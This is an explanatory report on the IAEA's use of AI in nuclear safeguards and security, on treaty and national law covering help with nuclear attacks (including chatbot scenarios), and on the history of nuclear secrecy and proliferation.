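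- From 9 to 12 November 2026, about 1,000 people attended the latest safeguards symposium. In its program, the IAEA presented the 2025 workshop as its most recent study of a new technology under the theme of innovation.

The December 2025 symposium dealt with electricity as much as software. Data centers used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and forecasters expected that share to double by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. The nuclear industry hopes to supply some of that power. Grossi had presented AI and nuclear technology as partners that September. Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025) quotes him as saying that with tools like AI, "the future is too exciting to miss." The UN's account of his opening speech to the General Conference a year later mentions AI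 only as a source of demand for nuclear power.

For AI used in power plants, the energy department mainly helps operators learn from one another. Schiff and Ashtakala note that national operators and research institutions drive most of the innovation. Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, France's EDF and two American national laboratories already use AI for tasks such as diagnosing mechanical faults. An IAEA network for plant operators has a working group on AI, which has also discussed computer security.

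The December symposium also gave nongovernmental experts from the United States and China an occasion to meet the following day and discuss how their governments might cooperate on AI and nuclear energy. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), describes the meeting as "track 2", meaning unofficial.

### What AI does for inspectors

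Inspectors have more material than they can comfortably review. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA had almost 1,400 cameras running in 2025, bought over 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. AI already helps with reviewing surveillance footage and with finding and ranking relevant public information, according to the IAEA's workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*.

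Surveillance is the easier of the two to automate, because a camera records the same room for years. Suppose a camera above a pool of used fuel takes a picture every ten minutes, or about 13,000 in 90 days. The inspector wants to know whether anyone moved a cask, the heavy container that carries used fuel, without declaring it. Software trained on pictures of casks picks out perhaps 200 images, including some false alarms. The inspector compares these with the operator's declared movements and asks about any that do not match.

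Loading a cask takes hours, so it appears in dozens of pictures. Software that misses one picture in 50 will almost certainly catch several of them if its mistakes are random. But if the plant starts using an unfamiliar type of cask, the software could miss it every time, so the inspector should also check a sample of the pictures that the software rejected.

Anomaly detection needs less advance knowledge of what to look for. The software learns what is normal for a site and flags departures, such as a radiation reading with no matching movement on camera. The workshop's experts thought that multimodal models, which handle images and text together, might detect unexpected movements after training on only a few labeled examples. They also suggested using AI to notice when a camera is about to fail, which would prevent gaps in the record. These were proposals for the department to explore and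 were not yet in routine use.

Analysts working with public information have to find a few relevant items among a great many news stories, scientific papers and other documents. A simple classifier can rank documents by likely relevance. A language model can also answer questions about them, though it may invent the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this problem. Software first finds passages in a chosen collection, and the model then answers from them, with references the analyst can check. This doesn't help if the collection lacks the right document or contains a false one that somebody planted. The experts warned of AI-made disinformation on an unprecedented scale and recommended considering smaller, more transparent models for sorting text.

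The IAEA buys about 2,800 satellite images a year, or about eight a day. That is few enough for people to examine, so AI would probably help more by comparing many images of one place over time, or by searching areas no analyst had thought to look at. It is hard to know how well AI works for this, because a model may do well on ordinary photographs and badly on enrichment plants, of which there are few examples. The workshop therefore recommended that the department build its own benchmarks, sets of test images with known answers, before relying on such models.

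The summary describes gains in effectiveness and efficiency but gives no measured results for any of these uses, such as hours saved, events missed or false alarms raised. Schiff and Ashtakala judged in January 2026 that many of the IAEA's AI initiatives in safeguards were still at an early stage. That is slow progress, since AI was already a symposium theme in 2018, though inspectors have good reasons to be careful.

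One of those reasons is that a finding has to hold up when the government concerned challenges the evidence. If inspectors see something odd, they ask the government to explain it, and may then request access or take samples. If doubts remain, the Board of Governors may find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors would struggle to defend an AI-generated suspicion score that nobody can explain, whereas they can defend a photograph of an undeclared cask. The workshop concluded that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions.

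According to the workshop's summary, AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", a description that newer models have made hard to defend. But the rule that humans must draw the conclusions does not depend on that description. Even if software becomes better than any inspector at reading images, member states will still want a person to be accountable for an accusation against a government.

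### Nuclear security projects, training and plans

The security division's AI work is mostly about protecting the AI that operators install. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes several activities:

- The IAEA approved a coordinated research project on the computer security of AI applications for nuclear technologies. In such projects, institutes from different countries work on a common question.
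- Staff continued drafting a technical document on what AI means for safety and security at power plants, research reactors and fuel cycle facilities.
- Staff took part in a national workshop in Riyadh on AI and emerging threats.
- University teachers in an IAEA network discussed the role of AI in nuclear security education.

The research project has the most practical aims. Researchers will develop ways to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems, build security assessment tools that use AI, and design training, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The project's results could eventually fill some gaps in the 2021 computer security guides. A separate project, started in 2025, covers drones and other uncrewed vehicles as threats and as tools for guards.

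Training has changed less. The IAEA held 144 training events on nuclear security in the year. The titles of its computer security courses cover fundamentals, regulation, inspections, industrial control systems and incident response, but none mentions AI, which suggests that AI does not yet have its own course. Teachers may well discuss it in class, and a country that still lacks computer security rules needs the fundamentals first.

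In 2026, a session at the IAEA's computer security conference dealt with gaining the benefits of AI while reducing cyber risks. Mara Zarka of VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, presented a paper at the conference on the risks of adopting AI in nuclear facilities. In April of that year, Rodney Busquim e Silva, who heads a section in the IAEA's security division, said at a VCDNP event that regulators and the agency would struggle to keep up with AI, especially in licensing. VCDNP reports that the panel also took questions on the effect of frontier AI models.

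A four-year Nuclear Security Plan sets the division's priorities. The Board approved the 2022–2025 plan in September 2021. Staff prepared the 2026–2029 plan in consultation with member states and scheduled it to go to the Board in September 2025. Any AI work that members want before 2030 should therefore fit under the new plan, or members will have to request it separately.

### Mandate, money and reach

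Member states decide what the IAEA works on. Its founding treaty, the Statute, is based on the sovereign equality of all members and gives each a seat at the General Conference. Requests from the conference shape even small activities. The IAEA's 2025 security report links almost every item to a numbered paragraph of the previous year's resolution, and the AI research project has four such references.

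This work continues despite a year without new resolutions. IAEA records show that members adopted resolutions on nuclear security and nuclear science in 2025, and the Board's plans continue. But the 2026 conference gave staff no new instructions on AI, in a year when the technology changed a great deal. If the deadlock lasts, new kinds of AI work will be harder to justify than existing projects.

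The IAEA's budget is also tight. According to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, the regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, out of total resources of €759 million. The regular budget has zero nominal growth, so inflation reduces its real value. Most of the remaining €317 million or so depends on voluntary contributions. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) reports that Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, called the operating environment more financially strained than ever.

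The IAEA's security work depends especially heavily on donors. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the agency's security office gained status and money from pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of leaders' meetings that ended in 2016. The pledges helped while leaders were paying attention. Voluntary funding is a poor basis for AI work because that work needs computing equipment and specialists every year, and donors can choose which projects to fund.

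The IAEA has no authority over AI developers, because its safeguards agreements are with governments and concern nuclear material. An AI company can attend a symposium in Vienna, but only a national government could require it to submit its model for testing or to make the model withhold an answer.

### Promotion and misuse

The public record supports the criticism that the IAEA promotes AI more than it examines misuse. Its largest AI event was about data centers and better reactors, its 2024 resolution lists benefits, and its security projects study how attackers might interfere with AI at a plant. None of these deals with people who use AI to learn how to make weapons material. Schiff and Ashtakala criticized the NPT debate for dwelling on AI's dangers, but that criticism applies much less to the IAEA.

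The IAEA can answer that it is doing its job, since its first objective under Article II of its Statute is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Article III adds the exchange of scientific information and the training of experts. Many developing countries joined for these services and would object if the IAEA began treating knowledge as a danger. But Article II also requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose, and its safeguards agreements require it to take account of technological developments.

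This answer is strong for AI models themselves, which member states have not asked the IAEA to police, but weaker for safeguards. The 2025 workshop summary acknowledges that AI may be used in enrichment and reprocessing, and leaves the prevention of misuse to policymakers and industry. Prevention may well be their task, but inspectors need to know whether AI changes what they should look for. The safeguards department already analyzes the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and how long each would take. It could, without a new mandate, examine whether AI shortens any of those routes.

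The department's Division of Concepts and Planning is the unit closest to this question. Its director and the head of information management wrote in their introduction to the workshop summary that the department must follow developments that could undermine safeguards. This duty has no published program or budget, and it concerns governments, because safeguards verify what states do. The security division deals with terrorist groups, but its AI projects are about protecting facilities, so neither division's work covers a group that uses AI to acquire weapons knowledge.

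## When is helping to prepare a nuclear attack a crime under the treaties?

Under the treaties, helping to prepare a nuclear attack is usually a crime only if the helper knows what the attackers intend and the attackers have begun to commit an offense, for instance by acquiring radioactive material. A lone planner with no material or device normally commits no treaty offense until the plan becomes an attempt, and asking an AI model for advice is very unlikely to count as an attempt. Britain and the United States punish some earlier steps under their own laws.

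### Two lists of offenses

Article 7 of the amended physical protection convention lists the crimes under that treaty (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2005). Article 2 of the nuclear terrorism convention lists the crimes under that one (Centre for International Law, *2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, 2005). Neither treaty creates an international court, so offenders stand trial in national courts under national law.

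| | Physical protection convention | Nuclear terrorism convention |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civil nuclear material and facilities | All dangerous radioactive material, devices and nuclear facilities, including military ones |
| Possession | A crime if it causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage | A crime if the person intends such harm |
| Theft and smuggling | Crimes even if the offender intends no harm | No separate offense |
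| Making a device | No separate offense | A crime if the person intends such harm |
| Attacking a facility | The offender must intend serious radiation harm or know that it is likely | The attack must release or risk releasing radioactive material, and the offender must intend serious harm or coercion |
| Threats | To cause serious harm with nuclear material or by attacking a facility; to steal material in order to coerce someone | To use radioactive material or a device, or attack a facility, if the circumstances make the threat credible |
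| Attempts | At unlawful handling, theft, fraud, smuggling or attacking a facility | At possession, making a device, use or attacking a facility |

The physical protection convention and the nuclear terrorism convention differ mainly in the intent they require. Someone who steals enriched uranium only to sell it commits an offense under the first but not under the second, which requires an intent to cause harm as well as an intent to do the act. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime manual *Fictional Cases related to Offences under the International Convention* (2022) applies this rule to thieves who take a cobalt source from a hospital truck to sell as scrap. Even if they know what it is, they commit no offense under the nuclear terrorism convention. The physical protection convention doesn't cover the theft either, because cobalt is not nuclear material.

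Lawyers could disagree about whether recklessness counts as intent. UNODC suggests that it should when people knowingly risk causing harm with radioactive material. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "with the intent to cause", and a court that interprets criminal law strictly might reject it.

Both treaties also cover accomplices, people who organize or direct others to commit an offense, and anyone who contributes to an offense by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". A contributor must act intentionally, and must either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know that the group intends to commit the offense. A supplier who wants only money can therefore be guilty if they know what the group intends.

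Neither treaty defines an accomplice. In UNODC's reading, an accomplice acts together with the main offender, while a contributor helps only at a certain point, like a student who steals radioactive iodine from a laboratory for a racist group. The rule on contributing does not cover help to a lone attacker, so someone who helps one would have to count as an accomplice to be covered. That is easier in countries where the term includes anyone who knowingly aids a crime.

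### Why most preparation falls outside

The main offenses in both treaties concern material, devices or facilities. Helping someone is an offense only if the act they are helped with is itself an offense. Neither treaty lists reading manuals, drawing up plans or questioning a chatbot as an offense.

Under the nuclear terrorism convention, two kinds of preparation are crimes if the person intends to cause harm: possessing radioactive material and making a device. Attempting either is also a crime. A person who tries to buy a radioactive source for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, can be guilty before the seller delivers anything. The physical protection convention covers some of the same conduct through its offenses of theft, fraud and smuggling.

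National law decides when preparation becomes an attempt. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In 1996, the Court of Appeal quashed the attempt conviction of a man found at a school with a knife, rope and tape, because he had not yet approached a child. American federal courts generally require a substantial step toward the crime, and they might well have upheld that conviction. A nuclear plot could therefore become an attempt earlier under American federal law than under English law.

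The nuclear terrorism convention also requires governments to take all practicable measures against preparations on their territory, including against those who "knowingly provide technical assistance or information". UN Security Council Resolution 1540 places a similar duty on every state. These duties bind governments, so a court could convict someone for such help only under a national law.

### How Britain and the United States go further

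Britain has a general offense of preparing for terrorism. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit terrorism, or to help someone else commit it, is guilty if they do anything to prepare, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. The intended act must meet the British definition of terrorism, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A man who wants to irradiate his neighbor over a property dispute would not be guilty under section 5, though he could commit an offense under the nuclear terrorism convention, which applies regardless of motive.

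Other British offenses deal with knowledge:

- The Terrorism Act 2000 forbids giving or receiving instruction in making nuclear weapons or using radioactive material. Giving instruction includes making it available to the public. Defendants have a defense if their purpose had nothing to do with terrorism.
- The same act forbids collecting or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research.
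- The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 punishes anyone who helps another person make a nuclear weapon, or develop the ability to make one, while knowing or having reason to believe that their act has this effect.
- The 2001 act also punishes disclosures that might harm the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that harm or is reckless about it. A separate power lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment.

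The United States has no general offense that covers a person who prepares for terrorism alone. It relies on laws against attempt, conspiracy and helping others. One federal law forbids providing material support, including training, expert advice and other services, while knowing or intending that someone will use it to prepare or carry out any of a list of crimes that includes nuclear offenses. Another law forbids knowingly supporting a foreign organization that the government has designated as terrorist, whether or not the organization has a nuclear plot.

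A third US law is more relevant to AI and weapons knowledge. It forbids teaching people to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or giving them information about making or using one, if the person sharing the knowledge intends a violent federal crime or knows that a particular recipient intends one. The Atomic Energy Act separately punishes people who disclose Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe the disclosure will do either, even when there is no link to a terrorist plot.

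### Four cases involving AI

Suppose someone who wants to build a dirty bomb asks a chatbot for help and gets nothing useful. If they have no radioactive material and have taken no other step, their questions are almost certainly too remote from the act to be an attempt under either treaty. If they already have material and intend to cause harm, they have committed the possession offense, and their chat history may be the best proof of intent. A British prosecutor could use section 5 even if the person had no material, provided their aim was terrorism. An American prosecutor would need to show a substantial step, and a few failed questions are unlikely to qualify. A conspiracy charge would also fail, because conspiracy requires at least two people and a chatbot does not count as a person.

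In the second case, the chatbot answers and the user passes the answer to a group they know is planning an attack. The rule on contributing to a group fits well, since knowing the group's intention is enough. But the treaties punish contributing to "the commission" of an offense, so if the group has only talked, a defense lawyer could argue that there is no offense yet to contribute to. A group that has bought a radioactive source in order to hurt people is already committing an offense.

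The lawyer could also argue that a wrong or useless answer contributed nothing, and neither treaty punishes an attempt to contribute. The American law on teaching and information applies even if the group never acts. Section 5 does too, but it requires the prosecution to prove that the user meant to help, not just that they knew of the plan.

The case would be harder to decide if the user had acted under pressure. In one of UNODC's examples, blackmailed employees give terrorists delivery details. The manual first lists these employees as contributors, but later says it is questionable whether they meet the test, because they only wanted to keep their secrets from being exposed. If UN specialists are unsure, national courts could easily reach different results.

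A developer who releases a model without knowing of any plot commits no offense under either treaty, even if an attacker later uses the model, because the developer did not aim to further an attack or know of a group that intended one. General awareness that criminals might misuse a product is not enough. UNODC is stricter about deliberate ignorance, but its example is a group of politicians who fund an organization whose intentions they know and then avoid asking for details.

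British law is less certain in this third case. If a model gives instructions for using radioactive material to anyone who asks, a prosecutor might argue that the developer has made them available to the public. The developer could answer that a model is not an instruction, and that the developer's purpose had nothing to do with terrorism. That defense should succeed for an ordinary commercial product. It would be weaker for a company whose own tests had shown that the model gave such instructions, although bad safety practice is still different from a terrorist purpose.

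In the fourth case, someone tells the developer that a specific user is plotting an attack, and the developer keeps serving that user. This is the developer's most serious legal risk. If the user belongs to a group that has begun an offense, the developer may be knowingly contributing to it. If the user is acting alone, the treaty rule on accomplices is the only one that might apply. Lawyers could differ on at least three points:

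- **Knowledge.** An anonymous accusation does not prove a plot. A detailed warning from the police, supported by the user's own messages, would be much harder to dismiss.
- **Contribution.** If the model refuses every dangerous request and only corrects the user's grammar, it is doubtful that the service contributes to an attack.
- **Action or inaction.** A company that runs the model on its own servers provides a new service with every answer. A developer of an open-weight model cannot cut the user off, so there may be no later act to punish.

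In a related civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by knowing that the group's supporters used their platforms. The companies had no link to the particular attack, so the ruling would give less protection to a developer who knew of a specific plot and kept helping the plotter. In Britain, the developer could also be guilty of failing to tell the police, because it is a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that could help prevent terrorism.

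Prosecutors may also not know whom to charge. The nuclear terrorism convention applies to acts by individuals, according to a United Nations summary. If one employee reads the warning and another keeps the service running, neither may have both the knowledge and the control that a conviction requires. The convention has no article requiring states to make companies liable, but a country can do so under its own law.

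### The duty to prosecute or extradite

A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". The prosecutors may still decide the evidence is too weak to prosecute. A government cannot refuse extradition just because the crime was political, but it may refuse if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their religion, ethnicity or political opinions.

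Most of the nuclear terrorism convention does not apply to purely domestic cases. UNODC's *Criminalization Requirements and Other Relevant Provisions of the International Convention* (2023) lists four conditions for this exclusion: the offense takes place in one country, the suspect and victims are its nationals, the suspect is found there, and no other state has grounds for jurisdiction. The first condition is harder to judge when a plotter in one country uses a cloud-based AI model that runs in another, because lawyers could dispute whether part of the offense took place abroad.

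The physical protection convention and the nuclear terrorism convention do not cover what armed forces do in an armed conflict, or the official duties of a state's military forces where other international law applies. Under the nuclear terrorism convention, "military forces" include people who support them under the state's formal command and responsibility. A militia that only receives money or drones from a government would not meet that definition, but it might argue that it is an armed force under the law of war. The convention also does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

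At a UN meeting in June 2026, officials counted 127 parties to the nuclear terrorism convention and 165 to the physical protection convention, of which 138 had accepted its 2005 Amendment, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Promoting the universalization and effective implementation of the International Convention*. All five nuclear-weapon states and India have joined the nuclear terrorism convention. Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea and Egypt are not on the list of parties in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, and neither is Bulgaria, which has a nuclear power plant. Pakistan and Israel have accepted the 2005 Amendment, but Iran and North Korea have joined neither treaty.

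Officials at the meeting presented a study that found mostly practical reasons for staying out of the nuclear terrorism convention. In its survey, 71 percent of respondents cited a general lack of awareness of the convention. This is plausible for small countries without nuclear plants, but it is unlikely to explain why Pakistan or Iran has not joined. Even among the parties, only 69 had named a contact point for other governments.

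### How often prosecutors use these offenses

No reliable public count of charges exists, although both treaties require governments to report the outcomes of many cases. Prosecutions seem to be rare. UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, warns in a guide for prosecutors that their next radiological or nuclear case "may be their first". Interpol told the June meeting that it had learned of 416 radiological and nuclear incidents in 2025, but these included improper shipping and waste disposal. Smuggling cases reach court more often than cases of preparing an attack.

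One American case did involve preparation. In 2015, a jury convicted Glendon Crawford, a mechanic from New York State, of trying to build a remote-controlled X-ray device to kill Muslims. The charges included distributing information about weapons of mass destruction. His helper, Eric Feight, pleaded guilty to providing material support. Undercover FBI agents had joined the plot, and Crawford never had a working weapon. If such a device can kill through radiation, it falls within the nuclear terrorism convention's definition of a device, even though it contains no radioactive material.

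Prosecutors often prefer a more familiar charge to a nuclear one. Dhiren Barot, whose plans for attacks in Britain included a dirty bomb, pleaded guilty in 2006 to conspiracy to murder. After polonium killed the former Russian intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko in London that year, British prosecutors charged the Russian suspects with murder, and Russia refused to extradite them. The small number of nuclear charges therefore understates how often prosecutors bring charges for such conduct.

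### Should the treaties cover preparation?

A new treaty offense could cover anyone who knowingly gives technical help to a person planning nuclear terrorism, whether that person acts alone or in a group and whether or not an offense follows. It would close the gaps in the second and fourth cases and help countries that have no law like those of Britain or the United States. The Council of Europe's 2005 convention on preventing terrorism is a precedent. It requires parties to punish people who teach weapons skills knowing that the learner intends to use them for terrorism, even if no attack follows.

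Mauro Miedico, director of the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, told UN News (2026) that terrorist groups had recruited AI specialists and that the threat had never been so high. A new offense would let police act before such a group obtained any radioactive material. But an AI specialist cannot supply that material, and police in many countries can already arrest a group that tries to get it.

Free speech is the main objection to a broad offense. The US Constitution protects even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on peaceful activities, though it distinguished this from independent speech. An offense that requires knowledge of a particular person's plan would probably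 survive a constitutional challenge, but a ban on publishing information that somebody might misuse would be much harder to defend.

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous nuclear answers also have reason to worry, because they have to ask the questions an attacker would ask. A legal defense may protect them at trial but not from arrest. In 2008, British police held Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, for about a week over an al-Qaeda manual he had obtained for his research. They released him without charge and later paid him £20,000.

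A narrow offense of knowingly helping to prepare a nuclear attack is worth adding, preferably in national law first, because amending a treaty would take years. A general offense of preparation is harder to justify in a treaty. Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and an offense based on what people think and read would give repressive governments another pretext for demanding the extradition of their critics.

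## Was it secrecy or scarce material that kept nuclear weapons from spreading?

Scarce material did more than secrecy to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and for industrial countries, political choice probably mattered more than either. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. The spread of weapons slowed over those decades even as much of what governments had tried to hide became public. Secrecy helped most where it covered the production of fissile material, but even there it only delayed determined governments.

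### From voluntary silence to Restricted Data

Physicists were the first to try to keep fission secret. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. Within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was asking colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish work on whether fission could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in the spring of 1939, and other physicists then saw little point in waiting. Szilard tried again in 1940, after the war had changed minds. American journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists that could ask for a delay in publication.

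In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He concluded from their silence that the Americans were building a bomb, and told Stalin in a letter.

By then the US Army was taking over the research, which became the Manhattan Project. The Army divided the work so that most people knew only what their own job required. Many physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory thought this contrary to the ideals of science (Harris, 2021, *How nuclear information has been hidden*). The policy also failed to keep the work secret from the Soviet Union, the government trying hardest to learn about it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that was later dropped on Nagasaki.

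Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published an account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials wanted an informed public debate and less wild speculation, according to a chapter by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The publication alarmed the more cautious British. The Smyth Report described in general terms how the Americans had made fissile material, but left out the design of the Nagasaki bomb. It also revealed that both enriched uranium and plutonium had worked, so another government starting a program later could safely concentrate on one of them.

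The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made wartime secrecy permanent law. It created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a category of information called Restricted Data. D'Agostino (2021), who interviewed the historian Alex Wellerstein for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that the category covers fissile material and nuclear energy as well as weapons. Lawyers later described this information as "born secret" because it is restricted no matter who produces it, without an official having to classify it first. The act also stopped sharing with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. A new act in 1954 kept the category but let private companies into the nuclear industry and allowed more sharing with allies.

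Wellerstein's history, *Restricted Data* (2021), describes this kind of secrecy as nearly unprecedented in American science and contested from the beginning. Decisions about what to release could look strange to outsiders. In 1950, *Scientific American* printed an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Although Bethe had relied on public information, the Atomic Energy Commission had the magazine burn 3,000 copies and cut several passages, because a statement by Bethe would confirm what an outsider could only guess.

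### Opening reactors, closing centrifuges

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies then declassified a lot of information about reactors, much of it for a 1955 conference in Geneva. France published its work on reprocessing. But peaceful and military knowledge overlapped. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Indian engineers had used openly available methods to build the plant that separated the plutonium.

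Smaller countries had also challenged nuclear secrecy. Kleemans (2023) describes how the Netherlands and Norway asked the United States for classified information in 1946 and opened a joint reactor in 1951. By 1960 their work was good enough that the Americans were asking Europeans to classify it.

The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, was the main reason for such requests. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) traces the policy to 1954, when Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a company in occupied West Germany. The State Department blocked the sale, even though the machines would have needed many years to make enough material for one bomb. In December 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's head of classification warned that an open design could give an "unfriendly nation" a way to enrich uranium with little energy (Marshall 1959, *Cooperation in the Field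 of Gas Centrifuge*). Two months later the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory reported that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. It estimated that producing weapons material would take Germany or Sweden about five years, Israel or Brazil about six and a half, and Egypt or Cuba about eight with outside help.

During 1960 and 1961 the American, British, Dutch and West German governments agreed to classify their centrifuge research. None of them expected much from the secrecy. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for someone to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make weapons material. John McCone, chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, thought a country like Switzerland could develop the centrifuge by itself, but he considered secrecy "worth trying". The West Germans feared that classified research would look like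 a weapons program. Then the talks leaked, and newspapers around the world reported how promising the centrifuge was.

The United States kept centrifuge information unusually secret. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for it, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment method and more than 500,000 for weapons information. Secrecy failed in Europe, where the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge designs in the 1970s.

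### The Nth Country Experiment

While diplomats were trying to keep the centrifuge secret, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection the secrecy of weapon design gave. It had a few young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967. The "Nth country" was whichever state would be next to get the bomb.

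Most of what is known about the project comes from documents that the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, obtained and published. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates in physics and no background in weapons. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions could not give them hints.

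After about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a design they considered credible without a test. Livermore's experts evaluated it on paper, and James Frank, a veteran designer, told the two it would have worked. Robert Fulton, a State Department official, saw "fairly serious" implications for export controls (Fulton 1967, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*).

The experiment is strong evidence that a state could work out a basic design for itself by the mid-1960s, but much weaker evidence that just anyone could. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank said no, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known, and they never had to make anything. They reported that the major expense for an Nth country would be plutonium. The plants would cost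 around $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred, which made the salaries of three physicists trivial by comparison.

The physicists needed security clearances from the start because any design they produced would be Restricted Data. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts were that the team had used public sources and that it had succeeded. Nearly sixty years later, the Energy Department was still withholding the list of public works the physicists had read.

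### The Progressive case

In 1979 a court had to decide whether the government could stop someone who had never had access to secrets from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had tried to work out the bomb's principle from interviews and published material. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article and sent the government a copy to check.

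The government sued, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found the information, and that the Atomic Energy Act let a court forbid its disclosure. It said publication would do immediate and irreparable harm by helping other countries build hydrogen bombs. The magazine replied that the information was already public and that the First Amendment almost never allows a court to block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

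Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He did not think the article was a set of instructions, but he found that it might let a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events, because he reasoned that a mistake about the hydrogen bomb could never be corrected.

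The injunction lasted almost six months. Meanwhile, other people looked for the same information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in weapons, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect, and the magazine printed the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional.

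MacKenzie and Spinardi think the lawsuit backfired, because it drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book in Physics Today, raises the question of whether something an outsider could discover had really been a secret. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped any country. But this is only a weak argument against secrecy, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a country without fissile material could not have used the article anyway.

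### Why a design is not yet a weapon

Scientists at the start of the Manhattan Project thought designing the bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to bother joining Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium.

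MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the difference to tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who insisted that even the best computer models did not replace the judgment gained by working for years beside experienced designers. According to their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995. If these designers retired without successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

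History offers several cases in which a country had a design and still struggled:

- The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description and Stalin's full support. It took four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.
- Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. It needed five years, and its atomic research staff grew to more than 5,000, though the first plan had been for fewer than 400.
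- Pakistan received a tested design from China, according to American officials, and needed several more years to master it.

But these programs also had to make their own fissile material, so, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit, nobody can say how long the weapon alone would have taken. They also admit that the first tests by the countries that followed the United States all seem to have succeeded, which doesn't fit easily with a theory that stresses unwritten skill. Their interviewees mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, and a crude device might require much less judgment. The interviewees may also have exaggerated the role of judgment because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests.

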